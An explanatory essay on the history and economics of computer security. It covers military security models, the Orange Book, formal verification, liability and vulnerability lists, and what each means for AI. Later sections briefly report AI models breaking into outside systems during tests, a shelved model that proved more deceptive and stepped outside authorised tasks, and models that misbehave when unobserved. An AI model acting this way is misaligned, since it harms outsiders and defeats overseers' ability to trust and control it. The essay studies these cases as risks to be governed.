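| Top secret | No | Yes |

The ban on writing down protects secrets from the programs an officer runs. The military trusts an officer with secret clearance not to copy secrets into an unclassified letter, but the officer may run a spelling checker in which a spy has hidden an instruction to copy every document into an unclassified file. The reading rule alone would not stop this theft, because the officer is allowed to read the secret document and the spy is allowed to read the unclassified file. The writing rule stops it without anyone having to inspect the spelling checker.

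Real systems needed exceptions. A program that manages printers must read top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to the unclassified printer, which breaks the writing rule. Designers therefore exempted certain "trusted" programs, and then had to show that each one deserved its exemption.

Programs could also leak information without writing to a file. Suppose the system stops anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A top-secret program can open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, and an unclassified program can receive the signal by trying to change the file. Such covert channels are usually slow, but designers could not remove them all without making the computer much slower.

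### System Z

Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem. In outline, a system that starts in a secure state always remains secure if every permitted change leads to a secure state. They thought this greatly simplified the designer's task, because the designer only had to check one change at a time.

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory answered in 1985 with System Z, which lowers every user and file to the lowest security level on any request. A clerk with no clearance who asks for a top-secret war plan therefore gets it. Neither rule is broken, because the clerk is now an unclassified user reading an unclassified file. Every state meets the definition of security, so the theorem applies. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean concluded that the theorem gave no reason to prefer the model, since one could also prove it for obviously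 insecure models. In *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), he argued that no definition based only on secure states could be adequate.

Defenders of the model replied that it was a tool for describing real systems, whose designers would never permit such a change. The computer scientist Ravi Sandhu explains in lecture slides that System Z can be ruled out by adding a condition called tranquility, under which levels never change. But that condition would prevent armies from declassifying documents, which they do in practice. A looser condition would allow only legitimate changes of level, which would require someone to define "legitimate".

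MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether System Z refutes the Bell-LaPadula model. McLean was right, at least, that the theorem cannot show that Bell and LaPadula chose the right property, since the same proof works for almost any property that can be checked state by state.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter definition, noninterference, which requires that nothing one group of users does can affect what another group sees. The definition also covers covert channels, but critics found it even harder to reconcile with a useful system.

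### The Orange Book

The military at first expected to pay for secure systems itself. By the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, preferred to publish criteria and let computer companies build products to meet them. The National Security Agency set up a centre to evaluate the products, and in August 1983 the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book because of its cover. The Defense Department reissued it in 1985.

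The table lists the main requirements of each class and the number of evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998. The counts come from yearly figures in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Some products are counted more than once because companies had new versions evaluated.

| Class | Main demands | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users can decide who may use their files | 1 |
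| C2 | Also records who did what, and clears old data from reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Also labels data by level and enforces the mandatory rules | 28 |
| B2 | Also a formal model of the policy, a structured design and a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | Also a reference monitor small enough to analyse, and a convincing argument that its specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formal proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

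Even class A1 required a proof only about the design. A planned class A2 would have required proofs about the code itself, but in the 1980s a specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would have taken 33 to 100 person-years. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" to verify a design while another team wrote the code. Peter Neumann, who had worked on a provably secure system at SRI International, disagreed. He pointed out that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that vendors would have released several new versions before anyone finished one.

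To get a rating, a company submitted its product to a team of government and contractor evaluators, who compared it with the criteria to decide which class it met. The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and understood each other's terms, but the evaluators had to apply the text to unfamiliar products. IBM expected a C2 rating for its access-control product RACF and got C1 in 1984, apparently because RACF did not ensure that new files contained no old data. Evaluators and vendors also disagreed about which parts of a system counted as "named objects", and their online forum on such questions grew to more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator wrote there that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant to security. Evaluators began to demand detailed design documents even for C2, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own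 programmers never used.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, came close to selling an A1 system for ordinary users. Its VAX security kernel, conceived in 1981, would divide one VAX computer into several virtual machines, simulated computers that could each run at a different security level. Customers could keep Digital's usual operating systems, VMS and Ultrix, and their existing programs.

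The developers had a working prototype by 1984. They built the kernel on a computer kept in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network, so that nobody could plant a hidden flaw. They also blurred the clocks that programs could read, to make covert channels based on timing less useful. Paul Karger and four fellow developers wrote in a 1991 retrospective that the kernel was fast enough for them to do much of their work on virtual machines running on it.

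Outside customers began full tests in late 1989, which the developers called highly successful. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. The formal specification was still incomplete, and the developers admitted they had never coordinated it with the programming as well as they wanted. However, they were confident of an A1 rating.

Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, said the market was too small and that stopping was better business than supporting an unprofitable product. The VAX models it ran on were by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Potential customers complained that it lacked support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, which the developers had left out to save time. Many customers were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations. Digital had plans to address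 these problems but did not expect to earn back the cost. Export controls would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies.

Some of the developers thought there were enough buyers. Lipner, who is also the historian of the Orange Book, has an interest in defending his own decision, but Honeywell's experience supports him. Its SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so the company aimed for B3. Engineers still study the VAX design, and *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) drew on it for advice about access control and keeping such systems small.

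### Why buyers stayed away

Slow evaluation made secure products outdated, which reduced sales, and low sales raised the price of each copy. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a defence network, received its A1 rating in 1991, seven years after development began and after five years of evaluation. Government agencies contributed to this cycle when they asked for strong security in a call for bids and then waived the requirement so they could buy something cheaper and newer.

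Commercial customers did not want the rules that the higher classes enforced, and faster evaluation would not have changed that. Class B1 is a good test of this because it had the mandatory rules without the heavy demands for proof. Vendors completed 28 evaluations at that level, but by 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need the rules and would not use them. Companies don't give their staff military clearances. Banks were more worried about someone altering an account than reading it, and the Bell-LaPadula rules do not stop a low-level user from overwriting a high-level file.

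The rules did not suit all military users either. They worked reasonably well at a Pentagon centre where programmers with secret clearance built models for analysts with top-secret data. But according to Lipner, the result was almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried them on a military message system similar to email. A person who handles mail at several classification levels keeps needing exceptions, and each exception weakens the guarantee.

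Each Orange Book class bundled features with assurance, so a bank that wanted a strong proof also had to accept the military's rules, even if it needed only a simple product. The Orange Book's failure therefore shows that few people wanted A1 systems at the price, but it leaves open how many would have paid for a proof of something they cared about.

Of the proposed causes, the policy and the small market explain the most. Export rules mattered for Digital, but they cannot explain why American agencies didn't buy. Missing features and slow evaluation made every sale harder, and revenue from a larger market might have paid to fix both. The military could shape the computer industry in the 1960s, but by the late 1980s it was one customer among many.

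### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The government responded by aiming lower. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, and C2 features such as activity logs became common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

European countries had meanwhile written their own criteria, so a company might need two evaluations. The Common Criteria, an international scheme agreed in the late 1990s, replaced both sets. It separates what a product does from how thoroughly anyone has checked it. A vendor states a product's security claims, and an evaluator tests them at a chosen level of rigour. A small device with one function can therefore have a formal proof without having to follow the military's rules.

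This made evaluation more flexible but did not make ordinary products much safer. Researchers looking for flaws in commercial software found that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. A rating could also be limited to conditions in which few people used the product. In 1996, the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive. In 2014, the American branch of the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features.

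The older approach had produced some good engineering. Testers in the early 1970s found serious holes in Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security in mind, but in *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) still considered it more secure than the systems in use when they wrote.

### seL4 and the return of code proofs

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed the kind of proof that class A2 would have required. A computer checked their proof that the C code of seL4, a microkernel, does what its specification requires. A microkernel mainly keeps programs apart, and leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to separate programs. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is fewer than two lines of C per person per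 working day, no faster than in the 1980s, though part of the effort went into tools that others could reuse.

Klein and his colleagues stated that their original proof assumed the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later proofs cover the compiled program on some processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. Proofs about secrecy do not cover timing channels.

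The kernel's small size makes it useful for isolating critical components from weak ones. In a US military research programme, testers who were given control of the camera software on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4 could not reach the flight controls. But someone still has to decide which programs may communicate, and a proof about the kernel does not make those programs correct.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change the economics of formal verification. Earlier, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to direct it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced a far larger effort, in which Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and had Claude write machine-checked proofs of security properties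 for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first because the original code lacked the property being proved.

These proofs are narrower than the one for seL4. For example, the proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not show that the library computes the right answer or that a larger program uses it correctly. Still, memory errors are among the most common serious flaws in C programs.

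### What cheap proofs would have changed

Proofs that took little human labour would have helped Digital and Honeywell with verification. They would also have weakened Neumann's objection that a vendor has moved on to a new version before anyone finishes a proof, since an AI can redo the proof for each version. Programmers could have spent the time they saved on features such as Ethernet support.

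Easier proofs would have helped evaluators less. A computer could have checked the proofs for them, but most of their disputes with vendors were about what the requirements meant. Easier proofs also would not have lifted export controls or made banks want military rules. System Z, an insecure design, would still have satisfied the Basic Security Theorem.

A law requiring proofs about AI systems could apply to every developer, whereas the Orange Book relied on government purchasing, so companies could ignore it and sell to other customers. But a badly chosen requirement would do more harm if no developer could avoid it. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly meant for stand-alone computers, and within a few years most computers were on networks. A rule written for chatbots might fit agents just as badly, and an evaluation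 that took five years would be useless for models that developers replace within months.

Developers would also have a reason to prove whatever is easiest. A company could present machine-checked proofs for all the software that runs its model without proving anything about what the model decides to do. It could have a model evaluated without internet access and then sell it with access, much as Windows NT earned its security rating on a machine with no network connection.

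Requiring a reference monitor is more promising. The small program that stops an email agent from taking forbidden actions is a reference monitor if the agent cannot bypass or alter it, and a kernel such as seL4 can help ensure that. But the Navy's message system suggests that people who rely on such an agent would soon want exceptions to any strict rule about their mail.

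## Why do known security problems stay unfixed?

Few customers would pay for a formally proved operating system, but many security problems go unfixed even though their fixes are much cheaper. In the early 1990s Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, studied how criminals stole money through cash machines. His *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that most frauds exploited programming errors and poor management, and hardly any involved breaking a cipher. For example, if a bank with 50,000 staff handed out cards and PINs through its branches, it could expect staff to steal some about twice every working day. Banks could have prevented much of this fraud with ordinary care, but whether they took that care seemed to depend on who paid for the losses.

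### Phantom withdrawals

In the United States, a bank customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank's experts said she must have made it, and the court believed her. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund any disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. They told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

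Despite this apparent advantage, British banks spent more on security than American ones and suffered more fraud, according to Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). Anderson and Moore blame moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless, and dishonest staff knew they would probably get away with theft. The banks also kept no central record of complaints that might have revealed a pattern. Stolen cards were mostly used near the victim's home, which the banks took as proof that the customer had been negligent.

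The American rule let some customers make false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

The countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, and Anderson was an expert witness for customers suing British banks. But the lawsuit produced evidence for his view. In June 1992 a British minister said errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions each day. Under pressure from the case, the estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000, or about 88 a day. According to Lippard's *The economics of information security* (2007), Britain later reversed its position on liability.

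### Why insecure software sells

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as a lack of technical tools. One problem is that attacks often harm someone other than the person who could prevent them. A computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects the machine from attack, but not even $1 for software that stops criminals from using the machine to attack Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging network operators for attacks launched from their networks, because they could then press their customers to install protection.

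Buyers also can't tell secure software from insecure software. The economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain the effect of this kind of ignorance. Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000, but nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are for sale. Similarly, a software company that spends money on security can't charge more for it. Anderson and Moore add that the company itself often doesn't know how secure its product is. In that case it isn't deceiving buyers, but it still isn't rewarded for making its product more secure.

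Independent testing could help buyers, but its reliability depends on who pays the tester. The American government ran the Orange Book evaluations for its own use. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, so vendors have a reason to look for the most lenient one. Website certificates had a similar problem. Benjamin Edelman found that about 3 percent of all sites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those certified by one large company.

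A company can also gain more by releasing a product first than by making it secure. Developers write programs for the operating system with the most users, and those programs attract more users, so a small early lead can grow until one system dominates the market almost completely. A company that delays its product to fix flaws may lose the market permanently. Anderson called it perfectly rational in such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security would make it harder for outside developers to write programs, just when the company most needs them.

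### How much should a company spend?

Even a company that bears the whole cost of an attack should leave some risks alone. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much it should spend. In their model, t is the probability of an attack and λ is the loss if the attack succeeds. Their product, tλ, is L. Without extra security, an attack succeeds with probability v. If the company spends z on security, that probability falls to S(z, v). The net benefit of the spending is

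[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions,

S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1),

where α and β describe how well the spending works. In both, the best amount is always less than vL/e, or about 37 percent of the loss the company would expect if it did nothing.

For example, let L be $400,000, v be 0.5, α be 0.00001 and β be 1. The expected loss is $200,000. For the first family, the best amount to spend is

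z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α = (√2 − 1)/0.00001 = $41,421,

or about 21 percent of the expected loss. This lowers an attack's chance of success from 50 to 35 percent and saves about $58,600. Spending the same amount again would save only another $32,000 or so, which means the company is right to live with the remaining risk.

Now suppose the company's customers bear half of the loss. The company's own L is then $200,000, and the formula gives (√1 − 1)/0.00001, which is zero, so the company has no reason to spend anything.

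Gordon and Loeb did not know whether the 37 percent limit held for every reasonable function. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), proved that it doesn't by finding cases that meet their original assumptions but where the best amount to spend is close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Without a technical condition about smoothness, it can approach 100 percent. For example, if a $200,000 expected loss shrinks almost in proportion to spending and disappears at $190,000, the company should spend nearly all of the $190,000.

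Mathematicians have since proved the limit for a much wider class of functions, but the review *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that it does not always hold. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still recommends 37 percent as a benchmark for budgets. This benchmark is hard to justify as a general rule because a company rarely knows which function describes its own risks.

### Users who ignore advice

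Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who choose weak passwords and ignore warnings are behaving rationally, though security experts often call them lazy. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours. The average loss is just under one second per user per day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

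Some security advice also does little good. A strong password does not protect against a fake banking site or a program that records what the user types. The average user had 25 accounts and only 6.5 passwords, so a ban on reusing passwords would have almost quadrupled the number to remember. American users also had little money at stake, because federal rules limited their liability to $50 if they reported a loss within two days.

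The law that made American banks careful therefore gave their customers less reason to take care themselves. This is a sensible tradeoff if the bank can manage the risk better, and a bank that sees every account can spot fraud that no single customer could. Herley's argument is weaker for people who have much more to lose than most. Losses might also rise if users who now take precautions stopped taking them.

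### What the remedies have achieved

Making a company admit its failures can change its incentives. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data, and other American states followed. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent, a small but real benefit. Customers who are warned can watch their accounts but can't repair the company's systems.

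Publishing a software flaw puts direct pressure on the vendor to fix it. Anderson and Moore cite work by Ashish Arora and colleagues, who found that vendors released fixes faster after public disclosure. They also found that attacks increased, but that the number of reported flaws fell over time.

Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding flaws helps at all when software contains very many of them. Anderson gives the example of a program with a million bugs. If a defender finds 100,000 of them in a year, there is only a 10 percent chance that they include the one bug a lone attacker finds. But Andy Ozment found that people independently rediscovered flaws in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system, so fixing a flaw there can stop a later attacker.

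Many companies now pay outsiders to report flaws, through programmes called bug bounties. Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied the programmes for the Chrome and Firefox browsers in 2013. Bounties accounted for about a quarter of the flaws fixed in released versions, and each programme cost roughly as much as one full-time security researcher. But both browsers had teams ready to fix the flaws. A bounty pays for finding flaws, and the backlog of 2026 suggests that fixing them is now often harder than finding them.

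Making software companies liable for flaws would address the incentive more directly, but the evidence from banks may not apply to software. Bank fraud consists of many small losses that a bank can predict and absorb, whereas one flaw in a popular program can hurt all its users at once. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if it were liable for such losses.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, relies on duties and fines instead. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, its timetable has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover,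 whichever is higher. It is too early to know whether the Act makes products safer.

### Who pays for a misaligned model?

An AI developer loses business if its model deletes a customer's files, but it may lose very little if the model harms someone who isn't a customer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The owners of such systems may not be customers, in which case they have no business to take elsewhere.

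American lawmakers have proposed several ways to hold developers liable for such harm, though none of the proposals is law. Under the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, outsiders would face fewer obstacles when they sue an AI company (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want both civil and criminal liability, for users as well as developers.

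*The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) supports strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. This would matter for AI because an outsider could rarely show which training decision caused a model's behaviour. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gaps and the renewed calls for legislation. But a separate EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects.

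Customers can quickly judge some aspects of alignment, such as whether a model follows instructions, but a short trial won't reveal that a model misbehaves when nobody is checking. The developer may not know this either, so a more careful developer may struggle to charge more for its product. Outside evaluations could give buyers better information, but developers who choose and pay their own evaluators would have the same reason to prefer lenient ones that vendors have under the Common Criteria.

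Competition adds pressure to release models early and limits what one careful company can achieve. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city in which each family guards its own stretch of wall, so the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch. If any one developer's model could cause a disaster, adding developers makes a disaster more likely, however careful the best of them is.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who test AI systems at Microsoft, argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that it is unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee AI safety. They cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing some output, a long enough prompt can draw it out. They conclude that developers should try to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They recommend break-fix cycles, in which testers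 repeatedly attack a model and developers repair it, a method Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They also want regulation that requires good security practices and punishes attackers. However, raising attackers' costs does not stop a model from causing harm when no one is attacking it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that developers don't always release first and fix later. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up the release despite strong competition, and no law required it to do so.

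The decision also fits the economic account. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and they would notice these faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It is less clear what a company would do about a fault that appeared only in its own tests and was likely to harm only outsiders. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

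### Losses that nobody can repay

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model, because people facing ruin don't simply weigh an average loss against the cost of preventing it. Liability also works poorly for catastrophic losses, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $1 billion. Even perfectly enforced liability would therefore give it far too little reason to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance would help only up to what insurers could pay, and no payment could compensate people for human extinction.

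British banks could also learn from thousands of small frauds. An AI developer might get no such warnings before a catastrophe, so rules for losses of that size have to work before the loss occurs. The draft SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

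## What do shared threat models and vulnerability lists achieve?

Public lists of flaws are meant to help companies fix flaws they would otherwise not know about, and shared threat models are meant to help them decide which attackers to prepare for. Better incentives don't help with either task.

### Analysing a payment form

Suppose a small shop has a payment form on its website. The customer types in a name and card number, and the browser sends them to the shop's server. The server sends the bank a payment request and stores the order in a database.

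STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended that every Microsoft product team use it during design. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* later matched each threat to the security property it violates. Applied to the payment form, the checklist might give these results:

| Threat | Property at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A criminal's copy of the form collects card numbers |
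| Tampering | Integrity | A customer edits the page to change the price from $200 to $2 |
| Repudiation | Nonrepudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop has no record to prove it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An error message reveals another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Availability | A program submits so many forms that real customers can't pay |
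| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | The server runs text from the name field as a database command, giving a stranger an administrator's powers |

A shared checklist of threats can help the designer of an online shop spot risks they would otherwise miss. A designer worried about stolen card numbers, for example, might never have thought that a customer could change the price. But the checklist doesn't show which threat the shop should deal with first.

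Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed starting from an attacker's goal and branching into the ways to reach it. At an OR node, the attacker needs only one of the branches, so the node costs as much as its cheapest branch. At an AND node, the attacker needs all of them, so the costs add up. Here is a tree for the payment form, with invented costs:

- Steal card numbers (OR): $1,500
  - Break the encryption between browser and server: $1 billion
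  - Read the shop's database (OR): $2,000
    - Type a database command into the name field: $2,000
    - Bribe an employee: $10,000
  - Collect numbers with a fake form (AND): $1,500
    - Build the fake: $500
    - Lure customers to it: $1,000

If the shop hires a firm to shut down fakes quickly, luring customers might cost the attacker $6,000, bringing that whole branch to $6,500. The attacker would then go through the name field instead, for $2,000, so the shop has gained only $500 of protection and should fix the name field next. Stronger encryption would add no protection. Schneier found the same with PGP, an email encryption program. Stealing a user's passphrase was so much easier than breaking RSA that the length of the RSA key hardly mattered.

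Both methods miss any attack that nobody thinks of. Schneier's remedy is to keep giving the attack tree to other people, perhaps for months, so they can add to it. Other shops with the same form can then reuse the expanded tree.

Kohnfelder and Garg also described dangers that software alone could not deal with. They wrote that if an administrator went rogue, "there is very little we can do". An AI agent with an administrator's permissions would pose the same problem.

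### The Dolev-Yao attacker

Researchers who want to compare results need to assume the same attacker. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls the whole network. This attacker can read, block, alter and redirect every message and take part as an ordinary user, but can learn nothing from an encrypted message without the key.

A login protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 shows why it matters that the attacker can take part:

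1. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Alice can decrypt Bob's number, so Bob concludes that he is talking to her. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that Bob can be wrong if Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest user, Mallory. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. He can't read Bob's reply, but he can forward it to Alice, who thinks it came from Mallory. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Mallory, who uses it to impersonate Alice to Bob. Bob can prevent this by including his name in his reply.

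Lowe then showed that a computer could find the attack by searching through the attacker's possible moves. Because many researchers adopted Dolev and Yao's model of the attacker, they could use the same tools on many protocols, including TLS 1.3. The model leaves out timing attacks and tricks such as changing an encrypted bid, because it treats encryption as perfect. But that assumption is explicit, so cryptographers know to study those attacks separately.

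### Following Heartbleed through the lists

Security products used to give the same flaw different names. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. Heartbleed, the OpenSSL mistake that let strangers read a server's memory, is CVE-2014-0160. With that number, an administrator can tell that a scanner's warning and a vendor's patch concern the same flaw.

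MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake. Heartbleed falls under CWE-125, which covers reading outside the intended area of memory. Programmers can use these types to look for similar mistakes in other code.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. For a flaw like Heartbleed, version 3.1 adds a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit to a score for its impact. Anyone could exploit Heartbleed over the internet without a password or a victim's help, which gives

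8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9.

The flaw exposed data but didn't let an attacker change it or shut down the server, so the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6. The total is 7.5, or "high". But under version 2, which was in use in 2014, Heartbleed scored only 5.0, or "medium". The loss of secrecy counted as partial in version 2 because attackers couldn't choose what they read, even though they might read the server's private key.

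Under the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw often gives the vendor up to 90 days to fix it before publishing. Neel Mehta of Google reported the Heartbleed flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April 2014. Engineers at Codenomicon found it independently within days, and OpenSSL learned of their discovery on 7 April. A second discovery made a leak more likely, so OpenSSL published the flaw and a patch the same day. The patch discards any heartbeat request that gives a false length.

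Servers were not safe until their owners had installed the patch and replaced any stolen keys. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues detected attacks within a day of the announcement. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only about 10 percent replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14 percent of those kept the same private key.

MITRE's ATT&CK, public since 2015, catalogues what intruders do in real break-ins, such as logging in with stolen passwords or copying data out. Defenders can watch for these steps even when an intruder uses a flaw that isn't on any list.

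### What severity scores and counts leave out

A CVSS base score rates how bad an attack could be. Many defenders use it to decide what to fix first, although that also depends on how likely an attack is. Microsoft's October 2026 release covered 1,415 flaws, 85 of them critical, but attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). According to CyberScoop, some defenders now prioritize flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. This helps them use their time well, but it doesn't protect them from being the first victim of a newly exploited flaw.

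The CVE list also depends heavily on one government's money. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the list would expire the next day. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the list's board announced a foundation to make the list more independent.

In 2026 the CVE list grew faster than its users had planned for. *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams had forecast 59,427 new flaws for the year. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, and that a VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI.

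VulnCheck found that attackers still exploited about 1.4 percent of the flaws, so the number of exploited flaws doubled along with the total. Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton reports that additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 percent while published flaws rose by 105 percent.

The percentage also depends on what people choose to record. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) explains that the Linux kernel team gives CVE numbers to bugs that may be harmless, reasoning that any bug could turn out to affect security. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, never calculates this percentage, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

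### More flaws than maintainers can fix

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent.

VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), used a lower figure, the 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) puts the number reported but not marked as fixed at 4,866. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the figure of 629 includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability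 data.

Neither figure shows that maintainers are ignoring real flaws. The ledger had grown by 4,613 entries in two months, so many reports were probably recent. Some were also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check findings. Its new service lets maintainers request unchecked findings.

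One of the AI-found flaws, CVE-2026-26980, was in the publishing program Ghost. It was the same kind of mistake as the one in the payment form's name field, and it let strangers read the database without logging in. The flaw scored 9.1. VulnCheck credits 442 flaws to Anthropic and lists this as one of only two that have been exploited.

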